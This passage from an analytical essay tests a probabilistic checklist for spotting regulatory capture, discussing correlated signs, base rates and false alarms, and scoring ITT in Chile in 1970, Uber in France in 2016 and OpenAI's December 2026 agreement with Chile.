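(2 ÷ 98) × 6 × 10 = 1.22, or about 55 percent

But these two signs are unlikely to be independent, because a firm's ordinary need for regulatory help can cause both. A firm in a heavily regulated industry may hire former officials who understand the rules, and it may also ask for many rule changes, some of which will be reasonable. The table changes only how often the signs occur together in innocent cases and keeps every other rate the same.

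| Innocent deals with the job sign that also show the rule change | Number of deals | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 49 | 55% |
| 20% | 196 | 23% |
| 40% | 392 | 13% |
| 50% | 490 | 11% |

In the last row, every innocent deal with the rule change also shows the job sign, so the job sign adds no evidence. Before multiplying, an official should ask whether one ordinary fact could explain both signs. If it could, it is safest to count only the stronger one.

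The share of deals that involve steering matters just as much. Two independent signs raise the probability that a deal involves steering to 23 percent if 0.5 percent of all deals do, and to 76 percent if 5 percent do. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, because undiscovered cases aren't counted.

A long list also produces false alarms, because it becomes normal for an innocent deal to show at least one sign. If twelve independent signs each appear in 10 percent of innocent deals, about 72 percent of those deals will show at least one (1 − 0.9¹²).

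Looking for a sign and not finding it is evidence too. In the example, finding no official who moved to the firm would lower the probability from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent. If nobody has looked, the probability should not change. Officials should record "absent" and "not checked" separately, because they can look the same in a summary.

If a suspicion has an 11 percent chance of being right, it is reasonable to write to the ministry and ask for documents, since this does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. At 55 percent, a formal investigation makes sense, but a public accusation would be wrong nearly half the time. Dávid-Barrett, drawing on work by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that to prove capture an investigator must show that the captors meant to change a policy, that they acted to change it, and that their action caused the result.

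An official can replace some of the invented figures with real ones by checking 50 ordinary contracts to see how often each sign appears in apparently innocent deals. If a sign appears in five of them, the true rate is probably between 4 and 21 percent. At 21 percent, a sign found in 60 percent of steering cases would multiply the odds of steering by about 3, instead of the 6 implied by a 10 percent rate. The rate among steering cases is much harder to estimate, because the known cases are those that left evidence.

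### Scoring ITT, Uber and OpenAI with public information

The table scores ITT in August 1970, a month before Chile's election, and Uber in June 2016, four months after France shortened its drivers' training. It uses only what an outsider could have known at the time. The last column scores OpenAI's agreement with Chile in early December 2026.

| Sign | ITT in Chile, 1970 | Uber in France, 2016 | OpenAI in Chile, 2026 |
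|---|---|---|---|
| Single supplier of a core function | Present | Absent | Absent so far |
| Withheld contract terms | Not known | Does not apply | Cannot be scored |
| Officials who join the firm | Partly | Present | Cannot be scored |
| Unrecorded meetings | Not known | Not known | Cannot be scored |
| Rule that matches a request | None known | Present | Cannot be scored |
| Threat during a debate | None known | None known | None known |
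| Matching home-government threat | Partly | None known | None known |
| Selective loss of access | None known | None known | None known |
| Secret payments | Not known | Not known | Cannot be scored |
| Fake supporters | Not known | Not known | Cannot be scored |
| Changed model answers | Does not apply | Does not apply | Cannot be scored |
| Weakened investigators | None known | None known | Absent |

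The list would have missed ITT. Its control of the telephone network was obvious, but foreign companies ran telephone networks in many countries without funding a presidential campaign. If this sign appears in 80 percent of steering cases and 50 percent of others, it raises the probability of steering only from 2 percent to about 3 percent. ITT's partial scores on two other signs add little. John McCone's seat on its board was public, but he had come from the CIA rather than from a Chilean ministry. A 1962 American law, passed after a Brazilian state seized an ITT telephone company, threatened to cut aid to countries that took American property without compensation. The law protected every American investor, so it was weak evidence of ITT's plans.

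Chilean voters in 1970 could see the propaganda against Allende but not who was paying for it, so an outsider couldn't have scored secret payments, the decisive sign. A fuller test would start from Chilean newspapers of the time, because later investigations mix what people knew in 1970 with what they learned afterwards.

The list works better for Uber. A former adviser to the transport minister had joined the company, and Neelie Kroes had just joined its advisory board. Uber had campaigned openly for easier entry to the trade, and the government had cut the required training from 250 hours to seven. The invented rates give a probability of 55 percent if the signs are independent, or 23 percent if a fifth of innocent cases with one sign also show the other. The lower figure is more plausible, because Uber needed regulatory help for ordinary reasons. Even 23 percent would have justified asking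 for Macron's messages.

By June 2016 it was too late to affect the rule, but the matching amendments had appeared in early 2015, about a year before the rule changed. Someone who compared the drafts then could have asked who wrote them while there was still time to act.

The Uber test also exposes a gap, because the company kept running an illegal service and used its customers as a bargaining tool, and none of the twelve signs covers that. An official could add a thirteenth sign, but Uber would then no longer be fair evidence that the improved list works. Masunda (2025), a study of coups in the African Union, has a similar problem. It concludes that its model could have given warning of Guinea's 2021 coup months in advance, but anyone who already knows that a coup happened can find signs that preceded it.

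ITT and Uber are both known offenders, so testing the list on them can show whether it misses offenders but not whether it raises false alarms. Scoring the taxi company that lobbied against Uber would test for false alarms.

### What the Chilean agreement leaves open

None of the twelve signs is known to be present in OpenAI's agreement with Chile. That is only mildly reassuring, because seven cannot yet be scored and the agreement is less than three weeks old, so the signs have had little time to appear.

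OpenAI isn't yet the sole supplier of anything under the non-binding agreement. Constantin reports that the two sides will explore using AI in the science ministry's own paperwork, and that a joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan. The official should score the agreement again when that plan appears, because the plan will probably show which functions are involved. The two sides have not yet agreed detailed terms that could be published or withheld.

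It is too soon to know whether officials who worked on the agreement will join OpenAI. The monthly meetings will be easier to score if the ministry publishes minutes. The official could also save the current text of Chile's AI bill and compare later amendments with OpenAI's public positions.

Checking for secret payments and fake supporters requires a search of accounts, invoices and social media, and a lack of press reports isn't enough to rule them out. To score changes in ChatGPT's answers, someone has to start auditing them well before the next election. This is probably the most urgent job on the list, because an auditor can't go back later and test an earlier model.

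The American export programme supports the agreement, but there is no known threat behind it. The last sign is clearly absent for now, because the Comptroller General has been able to demand information from the ministry. If the government cut the Comptroller's budget next year, the official would need to check whether other state bodies had faced similar cuts before connecting the cut with OpenAI.

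Entering zero for the seven unscored signs would make the agreement look safer than the evidence justifies, while treating OpenAI's secrecy clause as a warning on each would count one fact seven times. The most defensible estimate is still close to the official's starting figure. Scoring OpenAI's other agreements would provide a comparison, such as its May 2026 agreement with Malta to give citizens free access to a paid version of ChatGPT.

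### Who keeps the list

A warning system needs someone to maintain it. CoupCast, a project that used machine learning to forecast coups, began at the foundation One Earth Future and moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its contributors later had to update the data and code for a planned relaunch in spring 2025. A list that depends on one interested official in a science ministry could lapse just as easily, and a two-year gap might cover an entire contract negotiation. A state auditor would be a better choice to maintain the list because it already has the right to demand documents and doesn't sign the deals.

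That auditor would still need technical help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than their regulators. If the auditor relies on the supplier to explain what the system does, the supplier can influence how the auditor scores it.

Signs can also look harmless at first. Wu describes 51 fake accounts on the social network Threads that posed as Taiwanese citizens and made 7,032 posts, mostly advertising dating sites. Only 275 posts, or about 4 percent, attacked a political party, and they appeared during a campaign to recall legislators. An official who searched only for political posts would have found the network late. But looking earlier means spending time on spam, most of which never becomes political.

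Publishing the list would let companies and citizens challenge the scores, which protects innocent firms from vague suspicions they can't answer. Wu says Taiwan has tried to define interference by specific acts, such as covert funding, and to make the evidence public. But a firm that knows the list can avoid the signs, for example by hiring a former official through a law firm instead of directly. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the signs and the evidence but keeping secret the dates of its checks and the exact questions it asks chatbots.
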